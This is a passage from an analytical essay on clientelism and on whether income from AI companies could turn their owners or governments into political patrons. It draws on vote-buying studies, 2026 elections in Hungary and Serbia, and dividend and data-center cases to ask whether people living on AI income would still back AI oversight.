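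Firms can also pressure people through software. In 2020, Uber used its app to urge drivers to support Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let the company keep treating them as independent contractors. Some drivers sued, saying they felt pressured by a company that controlled their access to work. A judge declined to stop the messages, and voters passed the measure. A driver could wonder whether the app was keeping track even if Uber never found out how anyone voted.

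AI would both strengthen and weaken employers' political power. When jobs are scarce, each remaining job is worth more to the person who has it, so the employer can ask for more in return. Russian firms put pressure on workers in this kind of slack labor market. But employers have no such hold over people they don't employ. They might therefore become more powerful patrons to a shrinking number of clients, while everyone else looked to the government or to AI owners.

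### What AI owners have offered so far

The best-known payments from an AI owner to voters came from Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. In October 2024, while Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump, a political group he funded asked people to sign a petition supporting free speech and gun rights. The group paid people $47 for each registered swing-state voter they persuaded to sign, later paid signers in Pennsylvania $100 each, and gave one signer a day $1 million.

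American law forbids paying people to vote or to register, and the Justice Department warned the group that it might be breaking that law. Philadelphia's district attorney sued, calling the giveaway an illegal lottery. The group's lawyer argued in court that it wasn't one because the winners weren't chosen by chance, and its director testified that staff had picked them in advance as spokespeople who shared the group's values. The day before the election, the judge let the payments continue. A voter who felt cheated by the claim that winners were drawn at random then sued in Texas, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed.

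Musk did much the same before Wisconsin's supreme court election in April 2025. The group paid $100 to people who signed a petition against "activist judges". Musk first posted that he would give two people $1 million each to thank them for voting, then deleted the post and said the money was for spokespeople. Wisconsin's attorney general asked the courts to stop him, but the lower courts refused and the state supreme court declined to take the case. Musk handed over the cheques at a rally. The candidate he supported lost by about ten percentage points.

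Hicken suggests three ways to judge whether a payment to voters really has a condition attached, as clientelism requires: how narrowly the giver targets it, whether voters take money from several candidates, and how much effort goes into checking on them. The petition money went to almost any registered voter who signed in the right state. Signers could still vote for Kamala Harris, and nobody seems to have checked whether they did. The million-dollar winners come closer to being clients, because the group picked people who shared its views and expected public support in return. But it paid them only once, which makes them more like actors in an advertisement, whereas monthly payments on the same terms would have been clientelism.

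Musk's defeat in Wisconsin also illustrates an economic monopoly. He lost some money and prestige, but he could have made the same offer in the next election.

Other AI owners have proposed or made payments with no political condition. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5 percent of the company's value, landowners would pay a cash tax of 2.5 percent of their land's value, and the fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult citizen. Altman expected each adult to receive $13,500 a year after ten years.

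Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, calls that sum paltry and also objects to other basic-income proposals from technology leaders. In her view, these leaders present automation as inevitable and use the state to compensate the losers, while a few people keep control of the technology. Her objection applies better to a cash payment than to this fund. If companies paid the whole tax in shares and citizens kept them, citizens would own about 22 percent of those companies after ten years. But the present owners would probably stay in charge, because the stake would be spread over about 250 million people, many of whom would need to sell.

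In 2024, Altman suggested another possibility, universal basic compute. Everyone would get a share of a future AI model's computing time to use, sell or give away. A share of a company is property, so a court can protect it even if the company objects. But computing time has value only while the company runs the machines and accepts the user's requests. It would resemble the scrip that some American mining companies once paid their workers, who could spend it only at the company store.

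The table applies the contingency test to these payments and a few others.

| What the owner offered | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's petition payments, 2024 and 2025 | Sign a political petition; in 2024, also be a registered voter | One-off payment for a public act, with no check on the vote |
| Musk's $1 million cheques | Speak publicly for the group | One-off and political, close to a paid endorsement |
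| A basic-income experiment that Altman helped to fund, paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years | Selection by lottery among low-income applicants | Not clientelism |
| Michael and Susan Dell's 2025 pledge of $250 each for about 25 million American children | Age and postcode | Not clientelism, though the money goes into "Trump Accounts", which carry the president's name |
| The OpenAI Foundation's 2025 commitment of $25 billion to health and AI safety | The foundation chooses whom to fund | No political condition, but much discretion |
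| A year's free use of a paid version of ChatGPT in India, from November 2025 | Sign up during the offer | A sales promotion |
| Altman's American Equity Fund | Be an adult citizen | Programmatic benefit, if a government adopted it |
| Universal basic compute | None stated | Depends on who could switch it off |

The foundation is the hardest to classify. It held about a quarter of OpenAI when it made the commitment, a stake then worth some $130 billion. Its clients, if it ever had any, would be universities, charities and research groups rather than individuals. A charity that hopes for a grant may avoid criticising the donor without being asked, just as nobody had to tell Coca what to do. That possibility is a reason to watch such foundations, but it doesn't show that this one has used its money to discourage criticism.

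People can also leave most of these arrangements easily. An Indian who disliked ChatGPT could switch to a rival, and Google was giving away a paid version of its own AI at about the same time. None of these offers provided nearly enough to live on. An AI owner would become a full patron only if it paid for something people couldn't do without, could withdraw it from particular people, and wanted their political support.

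### Why an AI company might want clients

A company that doesn't need workers may still need public support. Hertog (2013) argues that private business in the Gulf can gain political autonomy only if it becomes more useful to society, by paying taxes, offering citizens investments and, above all, employing them. When a firm employs few citizens, few people would suffer if the ruler turned against it. An AI company with a few thousand employees and enormous profits would be in a similar position. By offering free services or paying a dividend, it could give millions of people a reason to oppose a new tax on the company or a plan to break it up.

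Such support wouldn't have to be clientelist. If the company gave everyone the same payment, people might defend it to keep the money coming, and those who favoured the tax would still get paid. The company would need to attach a condition to the payment only if it wanted active help from particular people, such as the residents of a town deciding whether to allow a data centre.

Whether a government or a company would be the more dangerous patron depends on which of them AI strengthens more. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for society and one too weak. They think very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor, either by giving the state unprecedented powers of surveillance and control or by giving private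 groups so much power that the state lost its authority. People would seek the protection of officials in the first case, and in the second they might turn to whichever company could provide what the state no longer did.

A government and a company could also share the role, as the Russian government and Russian employers did. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to take over discretionary decisions that officials now make. A company that ran a government's benefit system would know every recipient and could carry out instructions about whom to pay, which is much of what a broker does. A government that depended on the company's taxes and software might find it hard to refuse the company a favour in return.

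### Is this techno-feudalism?

Some writers call the power of technology companies "technofeudalism." In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that digital platforms have replaced markets with private estates. In his account, businesses pay the owners rent for access to customers, much as vassals owed dues to a lord, and ordinary users work for the owners without pay by producing data. The writer Evgeny Morozov had criticized earlier versions of the idea, arguing that these companies still invest, compete and seek profit like other capitalists.

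The label does draw attention to ownership. People who can reach customers, information or income only through a few companies are in a weak position, even if those companies take no interest in politics. Clientelism does little to explain how the companies gained control of that access or why they can charge so much.

But medieval lords needed peasants to work the land, and many tried to stop them from leaving. AI owners who needed no labor would have no such reason to keep anyone. The feudal comparison therefore doesn't explain why they would support people at all, or whom they would choose. Clientelism suggests looking at what people can still give in return, who else wants it, and what happens to someone who refuses. It also explains why a woman like Coca may go to a rally when no law requires her to and nobody has threatened her. Unlike a serf, who was bound by law and custom, a client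 can leave, but she often stays because she has no better option.

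## What does clientelism do to accountability and voice?

A client who stays with a patron because she has no better option also loses some of her power as a citizen. Voters are supposed to hold politicians accountable, but in Villa Paraíso, Matilde held Coca accountable. Stokes calls this reversal "perverse accountability", and it can happen while elections continue. Coca could vote against the Peronists, but she would risk losing her medicine for a tiny chance of changing who governed.

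A client who cares only about results will vote against the mayor if

π × G > p × B,

where π is the chance that her vote decides the election, G is what a better mayor would be worth to her, p is the chance that the present one finds out how she voted, and B is the benefit she would lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better mayor would build a clinic worth 1,000 to each resident, while the present one gives his clients medicine worth 100. If her vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the election, voting for the clinic is worth 1 to her. If she has one chance in twenty of being caught, it costs her 5. So she votes for the mayor, although she would gain ten times as much from the clinic. If enough other clients reason the same way, the town keeps a mayor whom nearly everyone would be better off without. Real voters also act on principle, which the formula leaves out, so some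 would defy him anyway.

### Favours in place of public goods

Public goods make poor rewards, because a mayor can't keep his opponents off a new road. A politician who relies on clients therefore has a reason to spend on jobs and medicine instead. He can also reward people with leniency. The political scientist Alisha Holland calls it "forbearance" when a government chooses not to enforce a law that it could enforce, for instance by letting street vendors trade without a licence. This costs a mayor almost nothing, and he can start enforcing the law again whenever a vendor disappoints him.

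Lo Bue, Sen and Lindberg (2021), in *Clientelism, public goods provision, and governance*, looked for the effects of clientelism in 161 countries between 1900 and 2017. They used V-Dem, a database in which at least five experts rate each country in each year. Their index of clientelism runs from 0 to 1 and combines how common vote buying is with whether parties attract supporters through policies or through goods, cash and jobs. They tested whether a country had worse government in the years after its clientelism was higher than usual, controlling for income, population and anything about the country that doesn't change over time.

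In the basic model, moving from the least to the most clientelism on the index lowers a country's score for universal welfare by 1.8 points on a scale of 0 to 5. That is roughly the difference between Nicaragua in 1975 and Portugal in 2017. In models with more controls, the same move raises corruption by 0.29 to 0.38 and lowers the rule of law by 0.16 to 0.20, both on scales from 0 to 1.

The welfare result is the least convincing of these. The experts rated how universal benefits were, but a benefit only for the poor can also follow published rules. Bolsa Família does, and it weakened Brazilian mayors. When Lo Bue and colleagues counted welfare laws instead, the most clientelist countries had only 0.20 to 0.25 fewer major programmes, against an average of 3.5. They did find that clientelist countries spend a smaller share of national income on education.

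Experts with a low opinion of a country's politics may mark it down on everything, including corruption, though Lo Bue and colleagues cite tests of similar ratings that found no such bias. Their method also can't rule out events that change clientelism and corruption together, such as a coup, and their estimates shrink a good deal when they account for what each country went through in each decade. So the study is good evidence that clientelism, corruption and weak courts occur together, but weaker evidence of how much one causes another.

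Two of the comparisons are relevant to an economy that depends on AI income. Clientelism was associated with less universal welfare in countries whose elections were not free and fair, but not in democracies. It was also linked to welfare and corruption about as strongly in countries rich in fuel and metals as in others, though its link to the rule of law was weaker there. This suggests that a government with enough AI revenue to afford both favours and public goods might not provide both. Lo Bue and colleagues also report a stronger effect on welfare where land is unequally divided. But their notes define the unequal countries as those where family farms hold more of the farmland, which is usually a sign of equality, so that result may be reversed.

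### Why clients may tolerate corruption

Clients have some reason to forgive a corrupt politician if they get some of the stolen money, and a politician who needs money for favours has an extra reason to steal. *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) mentions a Brazilian mayor whom a court sentenced to more than nine years for stealing from the school budget to pay for clientelism.

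If corruption and clientelism support each other, exposing one should weaken the other. Brazil offers a good test of this because its government chose municipalities to audit by televised lottery between 2003 and 2015. Teams of ten to fifteen auditors examined documents, checked that projects existed, and published their findings. According to earlier research on the programme, both courts and voters punished mayors whose corruption was exposed. So clientelism doesn't make punishment impossible, at least where someone else uncovers the corruption.

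Bobonis and colleagues used the rural survey from their cistern experiment, enlarged to include more households. The lotteries had picked 15 of the survey's 40 municipalities before the 2012 election. The table compares people in those 15 municipalities with people in the other 25.

| What people reported | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Received a private benefit during a campaign visit to their home | −3.0 | −51% |
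| Asked a local politician for a private benefit | −2.9 | −21% |
| Asked for one and got it | −3.9 | −44% |
| Talked to a local politician at least monthly before the campaign | −5.7 | −39% |

Politicians in audited places promised as much as ever during their visits but delivered less. Voters there also expected less from them. In a hypothetical game about sharing money, these voters thought the councillor they had voted for was less likely to return a favour.

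These effects faded. An audit during the most recent mayor's term cut requests by 4.9 points, while the effect of an older one was small enough to be due to chance. Fifteen municipalities is a small number, but the lottery makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of countries. The study doesn't show whether clients forgive corruption, because it measured how exposing corruption affects clientelism, not how clientelism affects people's response to corruption.

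### Asking alone instead of asking together

Suppose the hospital near Coca's home keeps running out of blood-pressure tablets. She can ask Matilde for a box, or she can join her neighbours in demanding that the hospital stock them. Asking Matilde gets her the tablets this week. A successful campaign would take longer but help everyone for years, and it would leave Matilde with less to offer.

Fergusson, Molina and Robinson, in *The Weak State Trap*, found this preference for personal requests in a large 2013 survey of Colombian households. They counted people as clients if they said they had considered benefits, gifts or jobs offered for their vote when choosing a candidate. Clients were more likely than others to have contacted a mayor, a councillor or a member of Congress, mostly for their own benefit, and less likely to have protested. They used fewer sources of political information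 and attached less importance to electing leaders by popular vote. They were still engaged in politics, though, and were more likely than others to identify with a party and to have a definite ideology.

About 18 percent of respondents were clients by this measure, and 19 percent said they normally agreed to buy things without a receipt to avoid value-added tax. Because people might hide both habits, Fergusson and colleagues checked the answers with a list experiment. They showed some households five things that a voter might consider, including gifts, and asked only how many applied. Other households saw the list without the gifts. The difference between the two average counts shows how many people considered gifts, without anyone having to admit it. The result was about the same as when interviewers asked directly, so Colombians apparently felt little shame about either practice.

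Tax evaders were 8 percentage points more likely than others to be clients, even compared with people of similar age, sex and ethnicity in the same municipality. Fergusson and colleagues suggest that someone who gives political support in exchange for benefits may not feel that she also owes the state taxes. A state that collects little tax has less to spend on public services, which leaves more people in need of favours. In the survey, clientelism was also about 9 percentage points less common in homes with a sewer connection.

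These are all correlations. Fergusson and colleagues estimate that unmeasured differences between people would have to matter about four times as much as the measured ones to explain away the link with tax evasion, so pure coincidence is unlikely. But they say the influence could run in both directions.

Clients were no poorer than other people, which is surprising given the evidence from Villa Paraíso. The question about jobs may explain part of this, since a public post or a contract can attract people who would never queue for a food parcel. The finding is also a reason not to assume that a comfortable AI dividend would stop people asking for favours. The link with taxes might matter less if AI companies paid most of them, but people could still go to an official alone about a missing payment instead of joining others to demand clear rules.

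### How favours help whoever is already in power

Clientelism is likely to favour incumbents and other dominant politicians, because a party in office can hand out favours while its rivals can mostly only promise them. Two experiments with real candidates in real elections in Benin, a small democracy in West Africa, support this.

For *Clientelism and Voting Behavior* (2003), the political economist Leonard Wantchekon persuaded four parties to vary their campaigns in Benin's presidential election of March 2001. The experiment covered twenty villages with an average of 756 registered voters. Most were in places where one candidate was bound to win, so the experiment was unlikely to change the result. In some villages, picked at random, campaign workers gave a clientelist message, promising that the candidate would look after the local region or ethnic group, for example by building schools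 there and hiring its people for government jobs. In others, they talked about national policies such as reforming education and health care or fighting corruption. The remaining villages in the same districts got the usual mixture of both.

In Benin, the clientelist message won votes for every kind of candidate and in every region. The policy message won votes in the south but lost them in the north, and it tended to hurt incumbents. Women responded better than men to the policy message. Candidates who wanted to win therefore had good reason to promise favours, whatever they thought was best for the country.

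The clientelist message in Wantchekon's experiment didn't make benefits contingent on how a person voted. A new school in the north would also teach the children of people who voted for someone else, and nobody threatened to take anything away from them. Wantchekon showed that voters like to hear that their own group will benefit, which is related to patronage but isn't the same as depending on a patron. The sample was also small, at twenty villages, and voters in one candidate's stronghold may not behave like voters elsewhere.

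Thomas Fujiwara and Wantchekon ran a more ambitious experiment during the 2006 presidential election, reported in *Can Informed Public Deliberation Overcome Clientelism?* (2013). Leading candidates agreed to replace their usual rallies in randomly chosen villages with town meetings, where residents discussed a candidate's policies and the campaign offered no favours. Voters in these villages reported less clientelism, and turnout was no lower. The meetings reduced candidates' vote in villages they normally dominated, and worked better for winning votes where no candidate dominated.

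This is the more encouraging of the two experiments because it suggests that people in Benin didn't simply prefer favours and could respond to policy if they had a chance to discuss it together. It also shows why a dominant politician wouldn't organise such meetings unless a researcher asked. The candidates who could most easily have changed the style of campaigning stood to lose by doing so.

### The case for the broker

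Javier Auyero thought that calling Coca a victim of manipulation missed most of what was happening. Residents close to Matilde seldom spoke of trading votes for medicine. They described someone who cared about them and could solve their problems, and Auyero called the circles around brokers "problem-solving networks". Residents outside those circles were more likely to see the same arrangement as dirty politics. The people who knew the brokers best also gained the most from them, so neither group was a neutral judge.

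Clients also have more choice than the word suggests. Voters in rural Bahia chose among rival candidates, and unemployed Argentines moved between brokers and protest groups. A broker who never delivers will lose followers, so clients can hold brokers to account, but only for favours. Coca could have left Matilde for a broker with better medicine, but switching would not have changed the hospital budget.

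Whether the poor would be better off without clientelism depends largely on what replaces it when it weakens. Auyero's defence is strongest if the alternative is neglect, since a woman who has just had a stroke gains nothing from the principle that pensions should be impersonal. Critics compare clientelism with decent public services, and it does badly by that standard. The two sides could both be right, since they compare clientelism with different alternatives.

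Brazil's audits reduced the number of people who asked for help and received it, and some of those who no longer got help presumably went without water or medicine. But the audits also reduced corruption by about 355,000 reais a year per municipality, according to an earlier estimate by Avis, Ferraz and Finan that Bobonis and colleagues cite. Bobonis and colleagues estimate that voters lost about 85,000 in handouts, so most of the stolen money was probably not reaching the poor. The second figure is rough, because it leaves out help that people asked for themselves and treats handouts from an election campaign as if they came every year. The study also didn't measure whether municipalities spent the savings on anything useful. Frey's research on Bolsa Família is more encouraging on that point, since it found that Brazilian mayors who lost influence over poor voters spent more on redistribution.

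In an AI economy where owners had no use for people's work or votes, the alternative to clientelism would be neglect, and a person with a patron would at least have someone to ask for help. But where votes still count, accepting a patron's favours may make it harder to win anything better, as it did for the labourers in Maharashtra whose landlords kept out the public works scheme.

### Can such systems last?

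Fergusson and colleagues call the Colombian pattern a trap because they see no easy way out of it. Clients aren't especially poor, so higher incomes might not help, and they pay less attention to political news, so information campaigns might not reach them. Clients also vote, keep their promises and stay in touch with politicians, so politicians have good reason to look after them.

Clientelism looks less permanent over a longer period. Britain, Italy and the United States had a lot of it in the first half of the twentieth century and much less afterwards. In V-Dem's ratings, it fell steeply from very high levels in Latin America and South-East Asia, though it has risen in sub-Saharan Africa since the 1980s. In 2026, voters in Hungary and Serbia removed ruling parties that had held power for well over a decade and were accused of using public jobs and benefits to win votes.

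#### Hungary

On 26 March 2026, about two weeks before Hungary's parliamentary election, an investigative group called De! released a documentary, *The Price of a Vote*. bne IntelliNews' *Shocking Hungarian documentary alleges ruling party uses mafia-style intimidation to buy votes* (2026) reported that it drew on more than 60 interviews. The film alleged that Fidesz, the party of Viktor Orbán, who had governed since 2010, ran a network to buy and intimidate voters in 53 of the country's 106 constituencies. According to BBC's *Orban's Hungarian government accused of mass voter intimidation ahead of election*, people in poor villages described mayors who provided work, firewood and, in one case, access to medicine in exchange for the right vote. These were allegations, and many of the witnesses were anonymous, but their accounts resemble what Mares and Young had found in Hungary years earlier,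 when officials used workfare places as a threat.

On 12 April, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, beat Fidesz by 53.2 percent of the vote to 38.6, with a record turnout of almost 80 percent, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). The electoral system turned that lead into 141 of 199 seats. International observers said Fidesz had enjoyed large advantages, and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026) lists the misuse of public office and resources among them.

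De! had also trained more than 2,400 volunteers to watch roughly 500 polling stations where it thought vote buying was likely. The headline of Átlátszó's *Vampires don’t like sunlight* (2026), an interview with the film's producer, credits the volunteers with stopping "the vote-buying machine". The Carnegie Endowment concludes more cautiously, from election returns and reports on the ground, that vote buying fell significantly in the places they targeted. That seems likely, but De! chose those places because they looked suspicious, and Fidesz was losing support across the country anyway. Without a comparison to similar villages that had no volunteers, it is hard to say how much of the change the volunteers caused.

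The state of the country probably turned most voters against Fidesz. Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day* names corruption, worsening public services, inflation and the enrichment of the elite as decisive issues. Two of these are problems that research on clientelism would lead one to expect. A party can buy the support of people in poor villages with firewood, but other voters are still affected when hospitals get worse.

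#### Serbia

The Serbian Progressive Party had been in power for 14 years and had around 750,000 members, more than a tenth of the population. Džihić (2026), in *The 2026 Parliamentary Elections in Serbia*, describes it as a machine for distributing jobs and controlling access to resources. Before the election of December 2023, the government paid out about 400 million euros to some three million people, or roughly 130 euros each. Much of this went to whole groups, such as pensioners, who kept it however they voted, so it was not clientelism despite its timing. But Džihić also reports payments to people who had marked their ballots for the ruling party.

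In November 2024, a concrete canopy collapsed at the railway station in Novi Sad, Serbia, and killed sixteen people. Many Serbs blamed corruption in the station's renovation, and students began protests that went on for nearly two years. In September 2026, President Aleksandar Vučić resigned early to lead his party's campaign and try to return as prime minister (Pipal, *International monitors raise concerns over fairness and safety of Serbia's election*, Associated Press, 2026). He lost the election on 25 October (Meduza, *Serbia’s student-backed opposition has defeated Vučić at the ballot box*, 2026). The students' list won 53 percent of the vote and 140 of 250 seats, even though observers reported "intimidation and pressure on voters" and the misuse of state resources (ODIHR, *Serbia, Early Parliamentary Elections, 25 October 2026*, 2026).

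Džihić attributes the victory to mass mobilisation, the students' bottom-up organising, and opposition parties' decision to stand aside to avoid splitting the vote. Two years of huge protests may also have shown each voter that many others were ready to oppose the party, as wide coverage of Bolsa Família seems to have done in Brazil. The protests also gave people who depended on the party a reason to doubt that it would still control their jobs after the election.

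#### What the defeats leave in place

Neither result proves that patronage had stopped working. Fidesz still won 2.4 million votes, and it might have done worse without the mayors. The Serbian party had 750,000 members, but that was only about a sixth of the number of people who voted in 2026. Patronage can keep a party in office when elections are fairly close, but in both countries too many people outside the network had turned against the government.

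Most of those people presumably had wages, pensions or family support that no party official could easily stop. The outcome is therefore a poor guide to a country where nearly everyone lives on an AI dividend and the ruling party can decide who gets it. People there might be just as angry about corruption, but far more of them would have something to lose by voting against the ruling party.

The winners have also inherited much of the power structure their opponents used. Džihić describes the Progressives' clientelist network as collapsing rapidly, but expects the power structures of the Vučić years to outlast the defeat and counts fighting clientelism among the new government's most urgent tasks. That government had not yet taken over in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Serbia’s Student Movement Wins 140 Seats in National Election* (2026), and Serbia was due to elect a new president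 on 27 December. In Hungary, Tisza has a large enough majority to rewrite the rules for public works. But the country's mayors won five-year terms in 2024, so villagers who run out of firewood this winter may still have to ask the same mayors for help.

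## Would people who live on AI income still support oversight of AI?

A Hungarian villager who needs firewood from the mayor has a reason to keep quiet about the mayor's corruption. A household living on an AI dividend might have a similar reason to keep quiet about a dangerous AI system. The household might also oppose safety rules because they would cost it money.

Oversight can mean testing a model, investigating an incident, blocking or delaying risky development, or breaking up or taxing AI companies. Each of these can reduce the income that pays for a dividend, but most can also protect or increase it.

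| Measure | How it could reduce AI income | How citizens could gain financially |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The company pays for tests and releases the model later | Testers catch a fault that would have done expensive damage |
| Investigating an incident | Customers leave and victims sue | Other companies fix the same fault |
| Blocking or delaying development | The company earns less, and a foreign rival may overtake it | The delay prevents an accident that would have ended the payments |
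| Breaking up a company | Competition lowers prices and profits | AI services cost less |
| Taxing a company | Shareholders receive less and the company may invest less | The tax can pay for the dividend |

A higher tax on AI would reduce the income of people paid from company profits but raise the income of people paid from the tax, at least until the industry shrank or moved abroad.

### Shared interest and fear of reprisal

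Coal miners often oppose a carbon tax because they share the owner's interest in the mine prospering. A miner who campaigns for the tax keeps his job if the mine stays open and loses it if the mine closes, like everyone else there. If the owner fires miners who campaign for the tax, the others may keep quiet for fear of reprisal. Only the second case is clientelism, because the job depends on political support.

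The two mechanisms also spread the cost differently. If a safety rule cuts AI profits, every recipient of a dividend loses money, including those who opposed the rule. A reprisal falls only on the rule's supporters, and it can fall on them even if the rule never passes. Adding the rule's cost to the earlier formula for voting against a mayor, someone will support the rule if

π × (h − c) ≥ p × L,

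where h is what the rule is worth to her and c is the income she loses if it passes. As before, π is her chance of deciding the matter, p is the chance that the payer finds out and punishes her, and L is what she then loses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an oversight rule is worth $3,000 to a woman who lives on AI income and would cost her $1,200. She wants it to pass because she would gain $1,800. If her support has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the matter, its expected value to her is $1.80. If giving that support also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $12,000 dividend, her expected loss is $12, so she stays silent. With no risk of punishment, she would support the rule. If the rule were worth only $1,000 to her, less than the $1,200 it would cost her, she would oppose it even in a secret ballot.

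People who live on AI income may therefore stop wanting oversight because they share the payer's interests, or still want it but be afraid to act. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing what people say anonymously with what they say when the payer can hear. As in Chile, a secret ballot would protect people when they vote, but not when they give evidence to an investigation.

### What would a safety delay cost a household?

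Suppose a household receives $12,000 a year in proportion to AI profits. If a regulator delays a new model and the delay cuts one year's profits by 10 percent, the household loses $1,200, a little more than one month's payment.

If payments follow a five-year average of profits, the household loses $240 that year and in each of the next four. The total loss is the same, but a family without savings could cope with the smaller cuts more easily. If the law fixes the payment and the government pays it from general revenue, the household loses nothing directly. The government may still collect less tax and have to borrow or cut other spending, but the household no longer has a special reason to blame the safety rule.

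A household might also gain financially from the delay. At the 4 percent return used earlier, its dividend is worth $300,000 today if it lasts forever. Financially, the delay is therefore worth losing $1,200 if it lowers by more than 0.4 percentage points the chance of an accident that would end the payments permanently. A family that can think only about the next two years has about $24,000 at stake, so it would need a reduction of more than 5 points. People who are short of money may oppose a delay that would benefit them in the long run, and they would notice the smaller payment but not an accident that the delay had prevented.

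### Alaska's dividend and its oil taxes

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the Permanent Fund, which invests around the world. For decades, the state set the dividend with a formula based on five years of the fund's earnings. The payment therefore depends more on financial markets than on this year's oil profits, and a rule that delayed a new oil field would hardly change it. Residents who qualify get the same amount whatever they think of oil companies, so they have no reason to fear losing it if they criticize them.

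Public services have been more exposed to oil. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, has no state sales tax, and for a long time got most of its budget from oil. In 2007, Governor Sarah Palin and the legislature raised oil taxes, and the next year, when oil prices were high, the state added $1,200 to each dividend. The legislature cut the taxes in 2013. Voters narrowly kept that cut in a 2014 referendum, and in 2020, 58 percent rejected higher taxes on the largest fields. Oil companies far outspent their opponents in both campaigns and warned that higher taxes would cost jobs and investment. Both results fit the idea that voters share the industry's interests, though it's hard to separate voters' own judgment from the effect of the advertising.

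Alaskans have defended the dividend itself much more consistently. In 1999, 83 percent voted against letting the state use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget. Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend in 2016, after oil prices collapsed. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger payments. The following year, Dunleavy vetoed $130 million of state funding for the University of Alaska, then settled for a smaller cut.

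A public agency that tested AI models would compete for money in the same way. People might tell a pollster that they support oversight and still vote for a politician who cut the agency's budget to pay a larger dividend.

### What shale booms did to elections

Local people got money more directly from the industry in the American shale boom, when companies began using hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, to extract oil and gas from shale rock. Wages and employment rose nearby, and landowners who held the mineral rights collected royalties.

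*Voter Preferences and Political Change* (Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan, 2016) reports that Republican candidates gained votes after these booms. The voting records of the areas' representatives in Congress also became more conservative, mainly because Republicans won seats from Democrats, and much less because sitting Democrats changed how they voted. Democrats who did become more conservative were no more likely to be re-elected. If AI income had a similar effect, legislators who favored oversight might lose their seats even if they softened their position.

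Shared interest can explain only part of this. People who collect gas royalties have a financial reason to oppose environmental rules, but according to JOP Blog's *How Fracking Increased Inequality in Political Participation*, representatives from fracking areas also became more conservative on civil rights and labor. Perhaps people became more conservative in general as they grew richer.

Another possibility is that fracking changed who took part in politics. *Voters and Donors*, the study the blog describes, combined data on gas wells in each zip code with records of individuals' political participation. Fracking lowered voter turnout and increased political donations, and both changes helped Republicans. According to the study, donors got more of the economic gains and fewer of the local nuisances. Representatives may therefore have moved further than the average resident wanted.

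The Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Fracking and the Rightward Shift of Working Class Voters* found that Republican registration rose and Democratic registration fell in Pennsylvania counties with active wells. It warns that it is hard to link these changes directly to drilling without following the same people over time.

An equal AI dividend would spread the gains more widely than shale did. But if a few people owned most of the shares, their donations could weaken oversight even if most dividend recipients supported it.

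### Counties that live on data centers

Loudoun County, a rich suburban county near Washington, D.C., may be the closest thing today to a community living on AI income. Data centers, many of which also do work unrelated to AI, supply about 40 percent of its general fund, according to Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue*. The county expects $1.3 billion from them in its 2027 budget, or roughly $3,000 per resident. The money helps pay for schools, police and parks rather than going directly to residents. The county's property tax rate fell from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025.

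People who live on an industry's money don't always defend it. Loudoun County benefits from data center money, but its elected supervisors voted 7–2 in March 2025 to end automatic approval for new data centers, with exceptions for some existing applications, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. In November 2026, they went further and paused applications for new data centers and electrical substations. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, connects the vote to a growing backlash in the region. The vote was seven to one, with one abstention, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian summary of trade press reporting.

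Neighboring Prince William County expected data centers to supply about 28 percent of its general revenue this year. In July, its supervisors unanimously rejected a data center plan covering nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026). The county also raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100.

These votes are good evidence that people can depend on an industry and still restrain it. But the pause covers only new buildings, and owners will go on paying tax on the 245 data centers Loudoun already has in operation or under construction. A safety rule that reduced the owners' earnings would be a harder test. Residents were also worried mainly about issues such as noise and the environment, so the pause is little evidence of whether they would support testing AI models.

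Loudoun may face a harder choice later. It taxes computers at a value that falls every year on a fixed schedule, so revenue drops unless operators replace their equipment or open new buildings. The county expects growth in this revenue to level off within five to ten years. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) attributes 69 percent of the increase in local taxes to data centers, and its aims include keeping dependence on them from rising further.

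Some local people already defend the data center industry because they profit from it. In Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*, Louisa County official Williams says that data center taxes could exceed the county's whole operating budget, and that a neighboring county would take the data centers if Louisa refused them. The Loudoun Chamber, a business group, criticized a new state tax on the industry and pointed to the contractors and small firms that benefit from data centers. But the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* supports making the industry pay more and proposes spending the recovered revenue on things like education and transport.

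At the meeting where Loudoun adopted the pause, an industry representative warned that a sudden change would lead to lawsuits and disrupt investment. A company would come closer to acting as a patron if it stopped upgrading its computers in Loudoun to punish the county for the vote, much as Singapore's government could punish an apartment block by delaying its repairs. Building elsewhere because it can't get a permit doesn't make a company a patron. There is no sign that any company has punished Loudoun by withholding upgrades.

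### Unions and campaign money in 2026

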